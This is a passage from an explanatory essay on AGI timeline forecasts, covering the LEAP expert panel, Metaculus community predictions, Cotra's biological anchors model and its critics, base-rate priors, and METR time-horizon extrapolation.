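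The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute looked for people a government would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and staff at think tanks. Twelve of the experts had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

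Experts receive $2,000 for a year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. These incentives seem to encourage some effort. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts and superforecasters together wrote over 600,000 words explaining their answers.

The institute has background information on the people it invited, so it can compare them with those who replied. Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. People with ties to it made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who replied. Staff at the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to people with ties to Effective Altruism and more to company staff, and the main results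 barely changed. But weighting can only correct for recorded traits. If the economists who joined are more excited about AI than those who declined, weighting will not correct for that difference.

In the spring of 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the panel allowed the institute to compare the same people's answers, the rise can't come from a change in who replied. The rise was modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

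### LEAP's date for AGI

This repeated question was part of Wave 8, a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute also asked for AGI dates in that survey and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 human performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

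The definition excludes robots and any system that nobody outside the company can buy. It is an easier milestone than HLMI, which covers every task and requires machines to cost no more than human workers. But the definition's own cost limit could still delay the date. A system that does a lawyer's work superbly for ten times a lawyer's pay would not count, even if it would be worth the price for AI research.

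A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the target more briefly, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The longer definition appears to be the one that matters, but quoting only the footnote would make the forecast sound like one about superhuman AI.

Panellists forecast the arrival of such a system indirectly. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Conditional on this happening, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

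The median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that news reports can easily omit by writing "experts expect AGI by 2050". The overall chance for each year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8, the probability that AGI arrives this century.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
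| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058. A curve with a long right tail would give a date a year or so earlier. The experts' unconditional median is therefore about seven years later than the published one. The superforecasters' unconditional median must also be later than 2047, but we can't calculate it the same way because the institute's summary gives no 75% date for them.

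This result is also approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, and the panellist who gave the median answer in one set may not have given it in the other.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Panellist B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Panellist C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

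Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the overall chances is 20%. The two methods agree when the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That is probably roughly true of a real panel, so 2057 is a reasonable estimate. The institute could settle this by calculating each panellist's unconditional date and publishing the median.

The range from 2039 to 2065 combines the median panellist's 25% and 75% dates, so it reflects how unsure a typical expert is but not how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that, in the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. If the AGI forecasts are similar, the panel's combined range is considerably wider than 26 years.

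### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

LEAP's best-known near-term result comes from its first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the institute misreported it for several weeks. Panellists read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow-progress world, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and home robots can unload a dishwasher, though not as fast as most people. In the rapid-progress world, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of major prizes and develops new cancer treatments by itself. The moderate world lies between them. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate.

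But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the difference, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This, rather than 23%, is their best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises the square of the error. If the institute had penalised the absolute error instead, their best answer would have been 20%, the share in the likelier case. If a panellist with the same expectations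 about the panel gave 23% as their best answer under LEAP's scoring, they would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and ended without a reminder of what kind of answer was wanted. titotal suspects that many panellists simply gave their probability of each scenario, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has said so. The published averages probably mix two or three kinds of answer, and nobody can now separate them.

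The institute asked in this way so that it could score its panellists, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but their votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the method is useful with stubborn people, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict fairly what everyone else will say. titotal accepts the case for some questions that can be scored, but replies that a forecast of votes doesn't show whether a person expects rapid progress or thinks the panel will vote almost at random. titotal suggests asking for the plain probability as well.

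The institute corrected the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The text now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error affected none of the paper's five main findings because each had other supporting evidence. That seems fair for the paper as a whole, but the affected question was one of only a few about AI progress in general. Anyone who still quotes a 23% chance of rapid progress is using the uncorrected version.

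Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario, the lowest option, already included household robots that forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, did not expect until mid-2032. The correction doesn't address this. A panellist who expected less progress could not say so, and the label "slow" may have made large advances seem like the minimum. A co-author of the paper replied that panellists had only to choose the closest match, so "slow" covered anything slower. The objection still holds for the robots but is now weaker for software. In May 2026 the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability.

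The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the worst of these problems because its answers are real probabilities that a majority will agree. They are still forecasts of the panel's verdict, and a cautious panel might take years to accept that AGI exists.

### Metaculus

Anyone can register on Metaculus and make forecasts. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin founded the platform, which scores the forecasts of thousands of users. Users enter probabilities directly instead of buying and selling shares in an outcome, as they would in a prediction market. For a question about a date, they draw a curve showing how likely they think the event is to happen in each period.

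Metaculus combines these curves into a community prediction, a median that favours recent forecasts. According to the *Metaculus FAQ*, the site keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. Forecast number n receives a weight proportional to e^√n. About 1,900 people have forecast on the main AGI question, and if all their forecasts still stand, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight. The community prediction can therefore respond within days to a new AI model, but it mainly reflects the views of people who forecast recently.

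Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This works well for a question that lasts a year, but the AGI question opened in August 2020 and is due to close in December 2199. Ten percent of its lifetime is about eighteen years, so the default setting won't withdraw any forecasts before 2038.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a forecast that gave more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. Giving better forecasters more weight evidently added little accuracy once there was a large crowd to average.

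The community prediction also leaves out AI forecasters by default, an omission that matters more as they improve. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that it remains an open question how far this skill extends beyond ordinary forecasting questions. The question of when AGI will arrive is far from ordinary, so the bots' record has the same limitation as the superforecasters'.

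The AGI question is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a single system to meet four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text. It must also answer exam-style questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the system must also be able to explain its actions.

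*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds these conditions too hard in one respect and too easy in another. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do most office work, or speed up scientific research, years before it could build the car. But none of the conditions requires a system to work independently on a long project or have an original scientific idea, so it could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. AI is already strong at exams and programming, so the date will probably depend on the Turing test and the robot, and meeting either condition would show little about whether AI can replace a researcher.

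Forecasts depend heavily on the conditions a question sets. Metaculus has a second question, about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot. In October 2025 its median was August 2027, about six years before the median for the main question. 80,000 Hours describes the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament as using the same definition as Metaculus, but their "advanced AI" question didn't require a robot either, so its conditions were easier to meet than those of the main Metaculus question. The superforecasters still gave a date twenty years later than Metaculus users did at the time.

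The median for the main question has moved as follows.

| When | Median date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | 80,000 Hours |
| Earlier in 2022 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| End of October 2022 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | Barnett's question page |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
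| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

Almost all of the change came between 2020 and 2023, when the median date moved nearly forty years earlier. Every later median here falls between 2030 and 2033. The newest is almost the same as the one from early 2025, but that date was then five years away and is now less than three and a half. In between, forecasters moved the date more than three years later and then back again, much as the AI Futures Project did. Opinion is also spread widely around the median. In early 2025, the middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038.

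Late in 2026, Metaculus users expect AGI in 2030, while LEAP's experts, asked in the spring, give a median of 2050 even assuming it comes this century. Different definitions explain part of the gap. LEAP's AGI must be on sale at a limited price and outdo strong professionals in every desk job, and most of a panel must then agree that it has arrived. But LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot, which should bring the date closer. The forecasters are also selected differently. The institute chose LEAP's experts and pays them to answer whatever it asks that month, while Metaculus users choose their own questions, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who forecast on AGI are unusually interested in AI. LEAP's superforecasters have records at least as good as a typical Metaculus user's, and their median is 2047. Their seventeen-year difference from Metaculus is probably due in part to who decided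 to take part.

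## Models based on computing power and base rates

Modellers calculate an arrival date from quantities that others can check separately, such as the price of computer chips, whereas people who give dates in surveys and panels can rarely show how they reached them. If a modelled date turns out to be wrong, critics can look for the number that caused the error.

The best-known model of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report by Ajeya Cotra (2020) of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a model that would count as transformative AI once many copies were running. The approach assumes computing power is the main limit on AI progress. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives some reasons for this. Researchers proposed many of today's methods decades ago, but these only became competitive once there was enough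 computing power to run them. Computation is also much easier to measure than the quality of ideas.

### Dividing a gap by a speed

The modeller first estimates how many arithmetic operations today's methods would need to train a system that reaches the milestone. The modeller then projects how much computation the biggest spender could afford each year, by multiplying spending, computation per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. The milestone becomes affordable when the projected computation reaches the estimated requirement.

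As an invented example, suppose the requirement is a million times larger than today's biggest training run, a gap of six powers of ten. Each year, spending doubles, algorithms become twice as efficient, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation. Supply therefore grows 5.6 times a year, or 0.75 of a power of ten, and the gap closes in 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 years. If supply grew tenfold a year, the gap would close in six years.

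| Growth in supply | Gap of 6 powers of ten | Gap of 9 powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 powers of ten a year | 8 years | 12 years |
| 1.0 powers of ten a year | 6 years | 9 years |

The second column of dates assumes the modeller has underestimated the requirement a thousandfold. At the slower growth rate, this error delays the date by only four years. Errors in the growth rate look smaller but build up every year, so they matter more when the gap is wide.

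Nobody knows how much computing power is required, so Cotra spread probability over a range of possible amounts. The chance of arrival by a given year is the total probability of all the amounts a developer could afford by then.

### The six anchors

Cotra estimated the requirement from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. How much computation it took to produce such a brain depends on what counts as its training, and Cotra considered six answers.

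| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network, with up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
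| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's summary and the weights from Cotra. Epoch AI mistakenly swaps the weights for short and long horizons.

The two extreme anchors, lifetime and evolution, are the simplest to calculate. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs around 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra set the lifetime requirement thousands of times higher, partly because machines usually need far more examples than people to learn a skill. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm performing 10,000 operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, that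 comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight between them. They start from a neural network that performs about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience, ten times the brain's rate. Its training cost is

operations per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons.

The number of lessons grows with the size of the network, at a rate taken from experiments on existing systems. The length of a lesson, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This may be only a word or so when a network is learning to write grammatical English, but might be months when it is learning to master new skills over several months. Cotra named the length of a lesson as the biggest source of uncertainty, and it makes the long-horizon requirement about 100,000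 times the short-horizon one.

Cotra then lowered the probability that transformative AI would need very little computation to train. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10²³ operations to train, at a cost of around $1 million. If so little computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. This adjustment removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and 10% from the short-horizon one, and hardly affected the others.

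The weights are judgments. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of computing power or less would be enough, but could see how someone might put it at one in three. In the model, transformative AI doesn't arrive this century if none of the anchors is high enough, so the total probability can never pass 90%.

On the supply side, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that algorithmic progress would halve the amount of computation required every two to three and a half years. The model gave about an 8% chance of having enough computation by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

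The model estimates the chance that someone could afford the computation for transformative AI, which is not quite the same as the chance that the AI would exist. Cotra thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when developers might lack data or have to satisfy regulators, and understate it late in the century, by which time researchers would probably have found another way to build it.

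### The same model with superforecasters' inputs

Anyone who disagrees with Cotra's assumptions can replace them and run the model again. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, did this with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants answered questions about chip prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar kept the model's structure and Cotra's entire distribution for the computing power required, because the tournament had no questions about either.

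| | Cotra | Tournament superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Enough computation by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

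The spending row for Cotra shows 2.5 years because the rerun used one figure for the whole period after 2025. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median moves to about 2090. A companion article by Hadshar puts it at about 2080, but the rerun gives a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which fits the later date better. Experts' inputs produced similar results, though their most optimistic inputs gave a 51% chance by 2050. In separate, direct forecasts, the tournament's superforecasters gave a date of 2060 for "advanced AI" and its experts gave 2046.

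The 2090 date results mostly from the superforecasters' forecast of slow growth in spending. They expected a training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and the price to double every 8.4 years, which would bring it to only about $300 million in 2050. By 2023, within a year or so of the forecast, developers had already spent more on a single run than the superforecasters expected for 2024. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* judges Cotra's spending figure for 2025 a bit too high and the tournament's much too low.

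The superforecasters' own views differed from the 2090 result. In the survey after the tournament, they gave transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared with roughly 35% in the rerun. They evidently rejected some other part of Cotra's reasoning, or thought that AI could match the brain without causing such growth.

### Cotra's revisions

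In August 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised the chance of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that the original report had overestimated the price of computation. It had used an older chip at its public rental price and assumed that developers would get a third of its theoretical speed. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the public price, and developers were achieving about half the theoretical speed. Together, these corrections cut the estimated price of computation to about a ninth of the original figure.

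A ninefold error is less than one power of ten, so it can explain only a small part of a ten-year change. The more important reason was that Cotra now required less of the model. The 2020 report described a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022, Cotra thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining abilities. Writing and testing code also gives quick feedback, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible. Cotra also expected chips and algorithms to improve faster than the report had assumed, as investment grew and AI took over some of the research. Because the requirement changed, the two medians describe somewhat different events, and people who doubt that automated AI research would quickly lead to the other abilities have little reason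 to accept the whole ten-year change.

### What the 2020 report got wrong

By early 2026, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reexamined the inputs to find out why, using a comparison John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch's data. Crox was checking a later model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, but most of the findings also apply to Cotra's model.

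Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but they did not account for developers making their training runs longer. Cotra's big error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure was 200%, or a tripling. With all the factors combined, supply grew by a factor of 3.6 a year in the older models and 10.7 in the data. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that difference on a logarithmic scale.

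In a rough calculation, the assumed growth rate changes the date by about ten years. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The median for the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, which is 11.5 powers of ten higher. Growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, supply would reach that level in about 21 years, in 2041. Growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, it would take 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 mainly because of an expected slowdown in growth after 2025. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

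Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an early system called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test they can target directly. Later work suggested that progress would instead be faster, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and progress on harder tasks was much faster.

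That adjustment was in the wrong direction, but Cotra's estimate would have been far too low even without it, since halving every 16 months means improving by about 68% a year. The superforecasters' figure, also for image recognition, works out at 54% a year.

A more suspicious explanation is that the report reached a date its sponsor would find respectable. A comment under *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, argues that any bureaucracy can commission a long report whose conclusion won't shock it. Alexander doubts this, because Cotra knew of only one other systematic study of algorithmic progress and so had little choice about that number. But Cotra had plenty of choice about the other inputs, and faster algorithmic progress was only one of several reasons for taking ten years off the median in 2022. This shows that a reasonable person could have used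 the same model to get a much earlier date, but not that anyone chose the inputs to suit the answer.

The report also understated how wrong its forecast might be. Alexander notes that it put the chance of AGI arriving by the current median date at under 10%. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that one cause was Cotra's use of single values for the rates at which prices and algorithms improve. Ranges would have made the forecast more spread out, and a formal test might then have shown how much it depended on algorithms.

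The model's estimate of how much computation AGI requires remains untested. Epoch could measure spending, prices and algorithms, but nobody can measure this requirement until someone builds AGI. Crox's rerun uses better growth rates, but its 2030 date still depends on the same kind of guess about the requirement. Alexander finds it encouraging that the date matches what many forecasters now expect, but the forecasts could agree and all be wrong.

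### Do brains tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, rejected the method altogether because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. On this view, neither the amount of computation that worms performed over a billion years nor the speed of a brain that works quite differently from a computer has any bearing on how much computing power engineers need.

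Cotra's defenders can cite Alexander's report that the odd anchors, the highest and lowest, roughly cancel out, so that keeping only the middle one barely changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies with the example of an economist whose average growth forecast is sensible, but who gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of generous aliens. Even though the two might cancel out, a prime minister would still question the rest of the forecast.

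The same post explains that rough guesses can work only if each has some connection to the truth. If someone multiplies five quantities and gets each wrong by a factor of about two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But averaging six estimates doesn't help if the reasoning behind all of them is mistaken. David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, and his main criticism was also of its "ecumenical" approach.

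A reader quoted in *Open Thread 422*, on Alexander's blog, made a more specific criticism of how Cotra estimated how far AI algorithms fell short of the brain. Cotra had compared other machines with their natural equivalents, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide almost no evidence about the algorithms of 2020. This is a serious criticism of that step, because Cotra needed it to estimate the state of those algorithms.

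Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. In his reply, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the result as something like a latest plausible date. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so if it would work by some date, a cleverer method might work sooner. Epoch AI similarly calls the result a "soft upper bound". Read this way, the report has held up fairly well, since it gave good reason in 2020 to think that transformative AI could arrive within a few decades, and faster progress since then doesn't contradict it.

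But Cotra also adopted 2050 as a personal median, and many people quoted it as a forecast. A latest plausible date does little to help someone decide whether to prepare for 2030 or 2045. The bound also holds only if the computing power actually required falls within the range of the anchors, which Yudkowsky's side disputes.

So far, Cotra's method has held up better than Yudkowsky's objection to it, though Yudkowsky was closer on the date. AI has improved largely because developers used more computation, as Cotra expected. The clearest exception came around 2024, when developers began getting better answers by letting models compute for longer before replying. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Cotra's model counts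 only training computation, so it leaves out gains from longer computation at reply time. Alexander thinks these gains are too small to matter much over a range of twelve powers of ten.

### Counting the years of failure

Davidson's semi-informative priors, also from Open Philanthropy, are based on how long people have been trying to build AGI and roughly how often comparable research projects succeed, rather than on comparisons with the brain. A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence, and these are called semi-informative because they use only a little information.

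The simplest version treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Let *p* be the chance of success in the first year and *n* the number of years that have failed since. The chance of success in the next year is then

1 ÷ (*n* + 1/*p*).

With no failures yet, the chance is *p*. Each failed year adds one to the denominator, so the chance falls as evidence builds that the problem is hard. AI research is usually dated from 1956, which makes about 70 failed years. If *p* is 1/300, the chance for next year is 1/370, or 0.27%.

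To find the chance of failure over a longer period, the modeller multiplies the chances of failure in each year. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%, though this figure depends heavily on *p*.

| First-year chance | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
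| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

This method leaves out everything people have learned about AI itself, so the formula gives the same 2.6% whether today's best system can prove theorems or can barely write a sentence. It also counts a year in the 1960s, when few people worked on AI, the same as a year in the 2020s, so Davidson also tried counting trials by the amount of research or computation instead of by year. If the next ten years contained as many trials as the previous seventy, the chance for the decade would rise from 2.6% to 70/439, or 16%.

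These percentages are starting points, to be combined with evidence about current systems. A forecaster who starts at 2.6% needs evidence about 37 times more likely if AGI will arrive within ten years than if it won't to reach an even chance. One who starts at 16% needs evidence about five times more likely.

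## Models based on measured progress and AI-assisted research

Some modellers start from how good AI already is, which brain comparisons and base rates leave out. They test current systems, measure how quickly the results are improving, choose a result that would count as reaching the milestone, and extrapolate to when the trend will reach it. More elaborate models also account for AI speeding up AI research. Since November 2026, that speedup has been the main argument for forecasts as early as 2027.

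### Time horizons

These forecasters have used METR's time horizon more than any other measurement. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI. METR then fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the rate is 50% or 80%. An AI with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds at about 80% of the tasks that take a person three hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes.

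If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, it follows the formula

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is the horizon today, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. The wait for a horizon of length H is therefore d × log₂(H/H₀).

In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If an AI needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, to automate coding fully, the horizon must become 645 times longer, which is 9.3 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take 37 months, until June 2029. If the AI needs three working years, or 6,000 hours, and the doubling time is 4.5 months, it would take 49 months, until June 2030. Other assumptions give the following waits, in months from May 2026.

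| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 20 | 23 | 26 | 40 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 33 | 37 | 42 | 65 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 38 | 44 | 49 | 76 |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 56 | 64 | 72 | 112 |

Raising the required task length from a month to a century, a 1,200-fold increase, adds less than three and a half years to the forecast if the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. The doubling time matters more, because the wait for any required length is proportional to it.

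METR originally estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months, which makes it about 3.3 times longer each year. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. In January 2026, it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

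The faster trend is hard to confirm because METR is running out of difficult tasks. It needs tasks that the AI fails to find where the success rate drops. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out that the apparent acceleration might therefore be a statistical artefact. Longer tasks are also expensive to make, since METR must pay skilled people to do them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would largely stop measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether the trend was accelerating.

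### What horizon would be long enough?

Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. When the AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the AI would need a horizon of 100 years.

There may be no correct finite threshold, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so on this argument the doublings must eventually come faster and faster, which modellers call superexponential growth. They disagree about when it will start and how strong it will be. With Kokotajlo's December settings, replacing superexponential growth with steady doubling delayed the forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) by five years, to 2034. Steady doubling with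 a shorter doubling time of about four months gave a forecast of 2030.

METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to mark, unlike much of a programmer's work in a company. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's set, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. At four months per doubling, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress and a factor of two or three equals four to six months, so the same AI can look almost two years further along on the first kind of work than on the second.

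Work that passes an automatic test may still not be usable. METR (2025) gave an AI agent a few real programming tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. An agent with an 80% success rate on a benchmark could produce usable code far less often at a company whose engineers have to maintain it.

The method also has two smaller problems. The people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a model that improves on some tasks can also get a shorter horizon. Kokotajlo guesses that neither problem makes much difference in practice.

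### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project built its model because extending a straight trend leaves out the effect of AI on AI research. METR described that effect in the introduction to its 2025 pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. According to some economic models, developers might fit many years of progress into months if AI agents could automate AI research. METR thought at the time that AI might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade.

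The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Developers raise it by buying more chips or finding better algorithms. The model's designers describe three stages, but it uses the same formulas in all of them.

The first stage ends when AI automates coding. In the original version, the modeller chose a time horizon for the automated coder (AC), and the model converted it into an amount of effective compute. The model then projected when a company would reach that amount, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for the help AI already gives programmers.

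In the second stage, AI gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coders can write experiments very quickly, but the company still needs chips to run them, so faster coding gradually helps less. With better taste, AI learns more from each experiment. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The stage will be short if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, or if taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

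After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better taste leads to better AI, which in turn has better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months and each later doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the next two take 7.2 and 8.6 months, and progress slows unless the company adds chips. If each later doubling instead takes 30% less time, the next two take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and any number of doublings would take less than 20 months in total, though physical limits would eventually stop the process.

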